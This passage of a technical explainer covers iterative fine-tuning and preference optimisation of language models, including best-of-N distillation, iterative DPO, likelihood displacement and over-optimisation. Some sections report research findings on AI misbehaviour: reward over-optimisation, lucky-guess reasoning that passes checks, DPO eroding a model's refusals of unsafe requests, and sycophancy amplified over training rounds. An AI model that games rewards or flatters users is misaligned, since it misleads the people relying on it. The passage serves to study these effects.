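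Normalisation also affects how much weight each prompt gets. If the developer divides each prompt's sum by the number of answers kept instead of the number drawn, the expected gradient becomes ∇p/p, which is ∇log p. Training then maximises the sum of log p over prompts instead of the sum of p. Suppose the model solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A gain of one percentage point adds the same amount to expected reward on either prompt, but it adds about nine times as much to the sum of log p on the harder one. Expectation-maximisation targets log p, so ReST-EM in its ideal form weights prompts differently from plain reinforcement learning.

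### Repeating the round

A developer can repeat best-of-N fine-tuning, each time sampling from the newly trained model. F(y) is the probability that one draw from the original model scores no higher than y. If the new model fits the distribution of chosen answers perfectly, the same probability for that model is F(y)^N. Each further round with a perfect fit raises it to the power N again, so it is F(y)^(N²) after two rounds and F(y)^(N^K) after K. K rounds of best-of-N are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-N^K from the original model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) bases an algorithm on this identity.

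The table below shows how the running example develops with N = 4. The last column gives the chance that two independent draws from the model are different answers.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 | 66% |
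| 2 | best of 16 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.182 | 0.815 | 2.81 | 30% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.00 | 0.2% |

Three rounds use 12 samples per prompt to achieve what would otherwise take 64, but the answers become less varied. After the second round, D has a probability of about 0.81 and C about 0.18, and after the third the model almost always answers D. If the reward model was wrong to rank D above C, few samples of C will be left to correct the mistake.

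Because the rounds compound, a developer can also optimise harder than they realise. If a reward model gives the best results at around N = 100, four rounds with N = 4 amount to best-of-256, which is too much optimisation.

Real training falls short of this ideal because the model is trained on only one winner per prompt and has to generalise from other prompts. The pattern still appears in experiments. When Sessa and colleagues trained a small summarisation model to imitate best-of-4, 8 or 16 from a fixed starting model, its reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N. When they repeatedly replaced the starting model with the newly trained one, using only N = 2 or 4, the reward kept rising, with essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL.

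A verifier, by contrast, scores all correct answers equally. After one ideal round of fine-tuning on all of them, the policy produces only correct answers, in their original proportions, and further rounds change nothing. If C and D are the only correct answers and C was originally twice as likely as D, their probabilities become 67% and 33%.

That holds only if the model fits each batch fully. Small steps on fresh samples give a different result. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer, and a softmax (exponentiate, then rescale to sum to 1) turns the scores into probabilities. The exact policy gradient then changes each score by an amount proportional to π(y)(r(y) − p). C starts with twice D's probability, so its score rises twice as fast at first. This widens C's lead, which makes its score rise even faster relative to D's. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, C has about 97%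 of the probability and D has fallen from 10% to about 2%, although D is also correct.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a more general result of this kind. They model reasoning as a walk through a tree of states, in which some steps are likely and others very unlikely, and some problems can be solved only by a path that includes an unlikely step. For instance, one can judge whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right or by doing the arithmetic, but judging whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires arithmetic. With enough training by REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO or GRPO without a KL penalty, the probability of the rare paths falls arbitrarily close to zero, and the model fails on the problems that require them.

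The gradient that Bu and colleagues assign to RAFT has an extra factor of 1 + log π for each step, which appears when one differentiates through the sampling as well as the loss. Developers normally treat the samples as fixed, so the REINFORCE result applies to RFT in small steps, rather than the RAFT one. Bu and colleagues also prove that rejecting easy questions and adding a KL penalty help preserve rare paths. The penalty works in the four-answer example because the optimal solution multiplies C and D by the same factor, which keeps their ratio. They caution that their setting is far simpler than a large language model.

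### Easy prompts, unsolved prompts and lucky guesses

If every prompt gets the same number of samples, the expected number of correct answers to a prompt is proportional to p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Ten samples per prompt yield, on average, nine training examples when p = 0.9 and one when p = 0.1. The model therefore trains mostly on prompts it can already answer, and the imbalance grows as prompts vary more in difficulty.

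The simplest remedy is to cap the number of answers kept per prompt, which reduces the data from easy prompts but doesn't add any for hard ones. Yao and colleagues describe an alternative by Tong and colleagues (2024), which continues sampling from a fixed model until each prompt has a set number of correct solutions. This balances the data but requires many samples for hard prompts. When p = 0.01, collecting four correct solutions takes 400 draws on average.

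Their own method, GVM-RAFT, divides a fixed sampling budget to make the gradient estimate as accurate as possible. After per-prompt normalisation, the variance that prompt i contributes is at most Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ), where nᵢ is its number of samples and Gᵢ measures the typical size of the gradient from a correct answer. Minimising the total for a fixed number of samples gives

nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ/√pᵢ

If the gradients are equally large, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets three times as many samples as one with p = 0.9. The prompt with p = 0.9 still has more kept answers, but the ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1.

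Applied as written, the formula would assign many samples to prompts that the model can't solve or whose reference answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore replace pᵢ under the root with pᵢ + α/pᵢ^(b−1), where α and b are tuning constants and b is at least 2. With b = 2, the allocation is largest at pᵢ = √α and shrinks towards zero for harder prompts. The algorithm estimates pᵢ and Gᵢ from a preliminary set of samples and updates the allocation every ten training steps.

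On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new allocation raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by about 3 points, from 36.4% with plain RAFT++. On the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy barely changed, going from 49.06% to 49.13%. Training the smaller model also converged two to four times faster in update steps, not counting the preliminary sampling. The evidence suggests that difficulty-based budgets save training steps more reliably than they improve the final model.

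Prompts the model never solves are a harder problem. With p = 0.01 and eight samples, the chance of drawing no correct answer is 92%, in which case the prompt contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. Their remedy, rationalisation, is to give the model the correct answer as a hint, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and delete the hint from the training example. In their arithmetic experiment, the untrained model got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds of training, it averaged 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

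However, a model that has been told the answer can write it down even when its reasoning doesn't lead there. This happened often in preliminary experiments by Yao and colleagues. Addition is a favourable case because the written working follows a fixed format. In free-form mathematics, a hint may yield more training data but lower its quality.

Wrong reasoning also passes the filter without hints. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on half the questions and guesses on the rest, 60% of its answers pass, and a sixth of those are lucky guesses that RFT then reinforces. Removing them requires some evaluation of the reasoning steps, because checking the final answer can't tell them apart from sound solutions.

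### Distilling the best-of-N distribution

RFT on best-of-N winners is one way to train a model to imitate the distribution π_N. Its loss, the average of −log π(y|x) over the winners, equals KL(π_N‖π) plus a constant, so in theory minimizing it is enough to make π equal to π_N.

One round of fine-tuning on the chosen answers achieves little. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method generates n answers and discards all but one. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) also found a poor trade-off between reward and KL. Both studies used learned rewards and a fixed set of winners from the starting model, so their results don't show that repeated RFT with fresh samples or a verifier would do as badly.

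BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, also uses the worst of the n answers. It starts from the factor n u^(n−1) by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u when rewards are continuous. The log-probability gap between the best and the worst of n draws therefore grows by (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). For uniform draws, log u_best averages −1/n and log u_worst averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so the expected growth is

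c_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18.1 for n = 8. The second part of the loss penalises the squared difference between the model's actual growth in this gap and c_n:

α × [−log π(y_best)] + (1 − α) × [log(π(y_best)/π(y_worst)) − log(π_ref(y_best)/π_ref(y_worst)) − c_n]²

The squared term has the form of IPO, a relative of DPO. On its own, it controls only the gap between the two answers, so the model can satisfy it by making both less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. The fine-tuning term prevents this by keeping the best answer probable.

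Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It came much closer to true best-of-n than fine-tuning on the winning answers did. DPO and IPO could match its win rates, but some of those models gave answers nearly twice as long. The same reward model selected the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n but not how well it works when the reward is faulty.

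Amini and colleagues reverse the divergence and minimise KL(π‖π_N). Fine-tuning on winners penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer that best-of-N might return. The reversed form penalises it for producing answers that best-of-N would rarely return. The distinction matters when the model can't match π_N exactly: the first loss tends to spread probability too widely, and the second to concentrate it. With continuous rewards, minimising the reversed form is the same as maximising

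E[log F(y)] − (1/(N − 1)) KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the standard KL-penalised objective, with log F in place of the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). In the running example, log F is −0.92, −0.36, −0.11 and 0 for A, B, C and D, so avoiding A matters far more than choosing D over C. Since the answers now come from the model being trained, Amini and colleagues need a reinforcement-learning algorithm and use PPO. They estimate F in advance from about 200 reference answers per prompt. N is then only a setting in the loss, so raising it requires no more samples.

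In tests on film reviews with GPT-2, they pooled the results of four training methods and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Their method produced half of these models, whether they measured reward by score or by win rate, and BoNBoN produced fewer than one in ten. On summarisation, where a separate, larger reward model judged the outputs, their method clearly beat standard PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones. Best-of-N itself did better than every trained model. BoNBoN's poor results conflict with those of Gui and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks and settings, and each found its own method best.

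Sessa and colleagues combine both divergences in BOND. In their summarisation tests with N = 8, weighting the two equally kept both low and raised the reward ranks about as much as using the reverse divergence alone. Fine-tuning on the winning answers raised the ranks less.

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, uses the N^K result to reduce the number of samples it needs. It imitates best-of-2 from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the model's past weights. For each prompt, it draws two answers from the anchor and one from the current model. The model trains on the better anchor answer by supervised fine-tuning. Its own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, which is log F for a median answer.

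On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and KL than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. With J-BOND, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but does have to choose when to stop training, because the anchor keeps moving and the KL keeps growing. The comparison measured reward with the same reward model that both methods were optimising, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer J-BOND's answers.

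## Direct preference optimisation in repeated rounds

DPO trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, whereas fine-tuning on chosen answers makes no direct use of the rejected ones. The original version of DPO takes these pairs from a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the developer builds new pairs in each round from the latest model's answers.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π∗ gave an expression for the reward:

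r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π∗(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π∗(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This removes the one quantity that nobody could compute. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model being trained, π, in place of π∗ and minimise the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected pairs:

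L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The DPO loss is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the score is an implicit reward computed from the policy itself, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the solution multiplies D's probability by 4.27 and C's by 1.57. The logarithms of these factors are 1.45 and 0.45, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

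The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference are identical, and approaches 1 for pairs the model ranks wrongly and 0 for pairs it already separates well. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

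### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference is the model before training.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −50 | −55 | −5 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −52 | −75 | −23 |
| Implicit reward gap | 0 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
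| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.54 |

The preferred answer has become e⁵ ≈ 148 times less likely. The loss has still dropped by more than three quarters, because the rejected answer has become about ten billion times less likely.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain why training tends towards this kind of solution. They consider a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Making the preferred answer certain would add only 0.92 nats to the gap. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats, and further cuts can widen the gap without limit. The loss can therefore approach zero whatever the preferred answer's probability, as long as it stays above zero.

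The DPO loss allows the preferred answer to become less probable, but that doesn't explain what causes the fall, since the gradient pushes that answer's probability up. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a DPO step on a single pair would always make the preferred answer more probable. In a neural network, though, all answers share the same parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of similar answers, which may include the preferred one.

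Researchers had blamed the effect on limited model capacity, multi-token answers or the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and show that it can occur without any of these. They trained models with DPO on one prompt with one-word answers, and the probability of the preferred word still fell to a low of between 21 and 96 percentage points below its starting value. Sometimes this was harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". In other cases, the probability went to a word with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

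Their explanation is geometric. A language model holds a vector for each word and scores the word by its inner product with a hidden state, which depends on the text so far. As a made-up illustration, let the vector for "No" be (−1, 0), for "Never" (−1, −1) and for "Yes" (1, 0.5). Training on "No" over "Never" shifts the hidden state in the direction of the difference between the two, which is (0, 1). That shift leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 0.5. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share has cancelled out of the update. (Training also changes the word vectors, which this illustration leaves out.)

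For longer answers, Razin and colleagues use the CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden states are across the two answers. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The preferred answers lost more probability on sets with higher scores, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

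Displacement can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from the model and labelled refusals as better. The model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so the training mostly favoured one refusal over another, and probability moved from refusals to compliance. The finding matters for iterative DPO because a model that already behaves well will often produce two similar good answers.

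There are several remedies. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Another is to add a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred answer, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, do:

L_total = L − α log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|

where |y_w| is the length of the preferred answer in tokens. If that answer has 50 tokens and α = 1, the new term in the example above rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The total loss still falls, from 1.69 to 1.25, so the term doesn't rule out displacement. It works through the gradient. The DPO loss pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up with a weight of 0.05 at first, but only 0.014 once the gap has reached 1.8. The added term contributes 0.02 throughout.

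In tests by Pang and colleagues, the preferred answers became less probable under plain DPO but more probable with the extra term. After one round on GSM8K, the model scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. In the refusal experiment, a similar term kept refusals from falling, but filtering the preference pairs raised refusals more.

Cho and colleagues object that a likelihood term large enough to help will dominate training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, its weight on the preferred answer's log-probability is at least ten times DPO's. But they analyse a version that does not divide by length. Pang and colleagues do divide by length, which reduces the weight for a 200-token answer to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05, so the objection has much less force against their loss. Cho and colleagues propose replacing π(y_l) in the loss with λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), which limits how much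 the model can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred answer's probability never falls below 1 − λ times its starting value if the loss decreases at every step.

### One round of iterative DPO

A round has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each training prompt from the current model.
2. Score them.
3. Form pairs of a better and a worse answer.
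4. Train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Make the trained model the new sampler, and decide whether it also becomes the new reference.

Developers can refresh the sampler after every round, every few updates or at every update.

Pang and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on GSM8K, starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat. In each round, they drew 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, checked the final answers, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They used up to ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three.

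The gains shrank quickly, perhaps partly because the problems stayed the same. Fresh samples still helped, since two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% for one round with twice as many pairs. Fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, as STaR does, reached 65.2% after one round. Pang and colleagues suggest it did worse because it also raised the probability of wrong solutions, which resemble the right ones in style and wording.

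A prompt yields a preference pair only if its samples include both a right and a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, the chance that N samples include both is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With 30 samples, it is 96% at p = 0.9 but only 26% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. As the model improves, easy problems therefore drop out of the training data, whereas in rejection-sampling fine-tuning they make up most of it. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two rounds, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions. For problems that the model never solved, they used the dataset's human-written solution as the preferred answer.

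### Which answers to pair

With a reward model, the developer has more ways to choose pairs. A common rule pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps every pair whose reward gap is large enough. It draws 16 answers per prompt, which allows 120 pairs, and keeps a pair if σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) exceeds a threshold η, where τ sets the scale. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the gap must exceed about 1.73. From the draws A, A, B and C in the running example, this rule keeps C over A twice and drops C over B and B over A, whose gaps are 1.

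In tests with Llama-2-7B, the threshold rule did best, and pairing the best answer with the worst came second. Pairing the best answer with a random one did badly, scoring below the starting model on one of the two benchmarks. Khaki and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, since the random answer is sometimes good. Lowering η from 0.90 to 0.85 helped, but 0.80 was slightly worse in two cases. The threshold rule also produced more training pairs than the other methods, so its lead may be partly due to having more data.

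In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that preference pairs should come from the optimal policy, since that is the policy being estimated. Their method, RSO, draws 64 answers from the fine-tuned model and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) until it has eight. This approximates sampling from the optimal policy, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). A reward model that compares two answers at a time supplies r and also labels the pairs formed from the eight accepted answers. As β approaches zero, RSO reduces to keeping the eight answers with the highest reward, which Liu and colleagues consider too reliant on the reward model.

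The two methods concentrate on different comparisons. In the running example, two independent draws are C and D 4% of the time from the base model and 27% of the time from the optimal policy at β = 1. RSO therefore uses more of its data to distinguish good answers from very good ones, while RS-DPO discards close comparisons. Close comparisons refine the policy near the optimum, but their labels are less reliable, and they can cause displacement if the two answers are also similar in content. Liu and colleagues report that RSO beat DPO on summarisation and dialogue, according to both human raters and models. They didn't test it on the benchmarks that Khaki and colleagues used, so the results don't show which method is better.

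A pair can also consist of two alternative reasoning steps that continue the same partial solution.

### Where the labels come from

Verifiers give the most dependable labels, but only for tasks with checkable answers. Reward models cover more tasks but make systematic errors. A third option is for the model being trained to grade its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the best-known example. In each round, the model writes answers to newly created prompts and judges them, and DPO trains it on the resulting pairs. Because the same model writes and judges, its judging can improve from round to round without new human labels. But nothing outside the loop corrects its errors in judgment, so if it overrates confident answers, it will learn to write more of them. Pang and colleagues avoided self-judging for mathematics because language models have difficulty verifying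 solutions.

SPIN, another self-play method, treats the human-written answer in a fine-tuning dataset as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected, so it needs no judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that once the model's answers are as good as the human ones, these labels become ambiguous or wrong.

### What the reference model does over several rounds

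If each round fits its data perfectly, the reward r stays the same, and the reference is always the original model π₀, then every round has the same solution, proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Further rounds can improve the estimate of that policy but don't change the target.

If each round takes the previous model as its reference, the solution after round k is π_k ∝ π_{k−1} exp(r/β), which Li and colleagues give as the closed-form update for this family of methods. Substituting one round into the next gives

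π_K ∝ π₀ exp(K r/β)

K rounds with a penalty of β are therefore equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/K. The table shows the running example with β = 5, a strong penalty.

| Rounds with a reset reference | Equivalent β | Probability of D | Expected reward | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.146 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.749 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
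| 20 | 0.25 | 0.964 | 2.96 | 2.12 |

If the reference were fixed, the first row would hold after any number of rounds. If the reference is reset each round, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total, so the developer controls over-optimisation through both β and the number of rounds. Repeated best-of-N fine-tuning behaves similarly, with the effective N rising to N^K after K rounds.

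Some methods fall in between. Li and colleagues note that INPO, a self-play method, keeps an extra penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Suppose that a quarter of the penalty's weight ties the model to π₀ and the rest ties it to the previous round's model. The coefficient of r/β in the exponent is then 1 after one round, 1.75 after two and 2.31 after three. It rises towards a limit of 4, so the policy converges.

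### When the same answer always wins

These formulas assume that labels are random in the way Bradley-Terry describes. If D's reward is 1 higher than C's, labellers should choose D about 73% of the time and C the other 27%. When a fraction p of the labels favour D, the average DPO loss on the pair, with m for the implicit reward gap, is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

which is smallest when σ(m) = p. With p = 0.73 this gives m = 1, the true gap.

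Iterative DPO usually labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, however small the difference in scores, so the probability p that it is preferred is set to 1. The loss is then −log σ(m), where m is DPO's implicit reward margin between the two answers. This loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum. Fitting the labels exactly would require an infinite m, and so a probability of zero for the rejected answer, whatever the value of β. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) cites Azar and colleagues' criticism that DPO overfits and ignores the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic.

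So training on best-against-worst labels doesn't produce π₀ exp(r/β) after one round, or π₀ exp(K r/β) after K rounds. How far the model moves in a round depends largely on the learning rate, the number of steps and when the developer stops. Pang and colleagues, whose right-against-wrong labels are also deterministic, chose when to stop by measuring accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. The K-round formula still gives the direction of the effect, because each reset removes the pull back towards earlier models.

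Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. In place of the reward, it maximises the probability of beating an answer from some comparison policy μ, minus the usual KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy keeps a finite distance from the reference even when the same answer always wins. The loss for a pair is

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

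The target of 1/(2β) follows from a case with two answers, one of which always beats the other. Against an opponent that gives each answer half the time, the winner scores 75% and the loser 25%, counting a tie as half a win. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by β gives the gap in log-probability ratios.

With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The 18-nat gap in the worked example above gives an IPO loss of 169, compared with 25 before training, so IPO would reverse that overshoot. But the loss would be zero if the preferred answer's log-probability fell from −50 to −55 and the rejected one's fell from −52 to −62, since the gap would then be exactly 5. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with both IPO and DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

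In IPO, the sampler also affects which policy is optimal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the objective as an explicit function of the comparison policy μ, so changing μ changes the objective. In the running example, D beats a random answer from the base model 84% of the time and C beats one 70% of the time, a difference of 14 points. Against an opponent that always answers D, their win rates are 50% and 27%, a difference of 23 points. Drawing opponents from a better model therefore increases the reward for choosing D over C.

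### Why fresh samples help

A fixed dataset often contains answers from other models or from people. If the model would never have written a rejected answer, making it less likely does little good. The dataset also has no comparisons for the mistakes the model does make, or for the answers that gain probability through displacement. Sampling again from the model produces these answers, and the next round can make the bad ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) and Xiong and colleagues (2023) give broadly this explanation for the advantage of training on the model's own responses, known as on-policy data.

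On one dataset, Khaki and colleagues trained a reward model using only the original human comparisons, then used it to label the language model's own answers. DPO on pairs of the best and worst answers gave better results than DPO on the same number of human comparisons.

The result is puzzling because a reward model trained on a dataset contains no information about preferences that the dataset lacks. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose that part of the benefit comes from the reward model itself. They used a "gold" reward model to generate preference labels, so they knew the true rewards, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same initial data in several ways. Each win rate below is an average of two comparisons, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's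 preferred answers.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69% | 2.67 hours in total |
| DP3O (offline, with reward-model probabilities) | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |

Iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round. In the standard procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, each round uses a different part of the prompts, so a comparison after one round would favour the offline method.

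Their proposed method, DP3O, samples no new answers. It trains a separate reward model on the dataset and mixes that model's predicted probabilities into the DPO labels, so that a close pair might count as 60:40 instead of 100:0. This closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. A separate reward model predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even though both started from the same network. It was also less prone to overfitting and, unlike the implicit reward, could not memorise randomly flipped labels.

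The other half of the gap remains, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Fresh samples probably explain some of this remaining half, as they acknowledge. Their experiment used one small model and a simulated labeller, so the split could be quite different with other models or labellers.

Sampling from the current model rarely produces answers to which the model assigns low probability, and if an answer never appears, no comparison can show that it is better than the others. Exploration bonuses make such answers more likely to appear. XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), for example, adds a term to the online DPO loss that lowers the log-probability of answers drawn from the reference model. Since probabilities sum to 1, this moves some probability towards less typical answers. If these turn out to be bad, a later round lowers their probability again. The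 bonus is useful only if a reliable judge scores the unusual answers, because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike its training data.

### Length, over-optimisation and drifting traits

Small biases in the labels can accumulate over rounds. Suppose that a reward model overvalues a long answer by 0.1 compared with an equally good short one, and that β = 0.1. One ideal round multiplies the odds of the long answer by e ≈ 2.7. After three rounds, the odds are about 20 times higher if the reference is reset each round, but only 2.7 times higher if it is fixed. Even a single round of DPO made answers much longer in some of Gui and colleagues' tests. Ren and colleagues (2024) argue from a theoretical model that repeated training amplifies a model's existing biases, and they observed this for length in an on-policy DPO experiment.

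DPO is also vulnerable to over-optimisation. It has no separate reward model but still fits an implicit one to limited data, and iterative DPO usually adds a separate one. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels, iterative DPO still finished with a higher win rate than offline DPO (54.40% against 49.13%). With 45% flipped, its win rate fell from 19.34% in the first round to 12.80% in the second and 11.33% in the third, while offline DPO scored 37.62%. By the end, the iterative model's true reward was 1.5 points below that of the model it started from. Flipped labels in a fixed dataset are independent errors that partly cancel out, but an inaccurate reward model makes consistent errors, and choosing its highest- and lowest-scoring answers selects for them.

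*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that replacing the KL penalty in DPO with a χ² divergence makes the method provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO. The χ² penalty resists large changes to the policy more strongly. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so one badly overrated answer can end up with most of the probability. The factor grows only linearly under a χ² penalty.

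A model trained repeatedly on its own answers might also exaggerate traits that nobody chose to reward. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, misanthropy or sycophancy, and training each generation on answers from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Another language model rated how strongly each generation showed the trait.

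With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. The few increases were fragile, and one never recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. These experiments didn't filter the answers, so they don't show what happens in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where a reward model might favour the trait.

With DPO, the trait grew stronger over a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs until it reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. Each round changes a model by a limited amount, and restarting discards those changes instead of letting them accumulate.

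The amplified DPO models also remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short. Supervised models that showed amplification tended to become incoherent, in one case producing strings of emojis, which would be easy to notice. Roe and colleagues therefore regard continual DPO as the most worrying of the settings they tried.

Their pairs were unusual, however. After the first round, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model or, in one variant, the previous model. This imitates users who consistently prefer the latest version. Training on these pairs therefore reinforced whatever distinguished the new model from the old, including the trait. In ordinary iterative DPO, both answers come from the same model and a judge chooses between them, so a trait should grow only if the judge favours it or something that accompanies it.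 Sycophancy could plausibly grow this way, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. The experiments also used small training datasets and only 12 evaluation questions per trait.

Restarting limits how far unwanted traits can build up, but it limits improvements in the same way. These experiments did not measure that drawback. A developer can reduce it by restarting from the initial model while training on pairs from the newest one, so that the data still improve from round to round.

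## Fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning compared

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a maths problem and a verifier accepts two of them. RFT makes those two more probable and ignores the other six. DPO takes one right and one wrong answer and trains the model to favour the right one over the wrong one. GRPO uses all eight. Their mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

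| | Weight on right answers | Weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 on each of the two | 0 |
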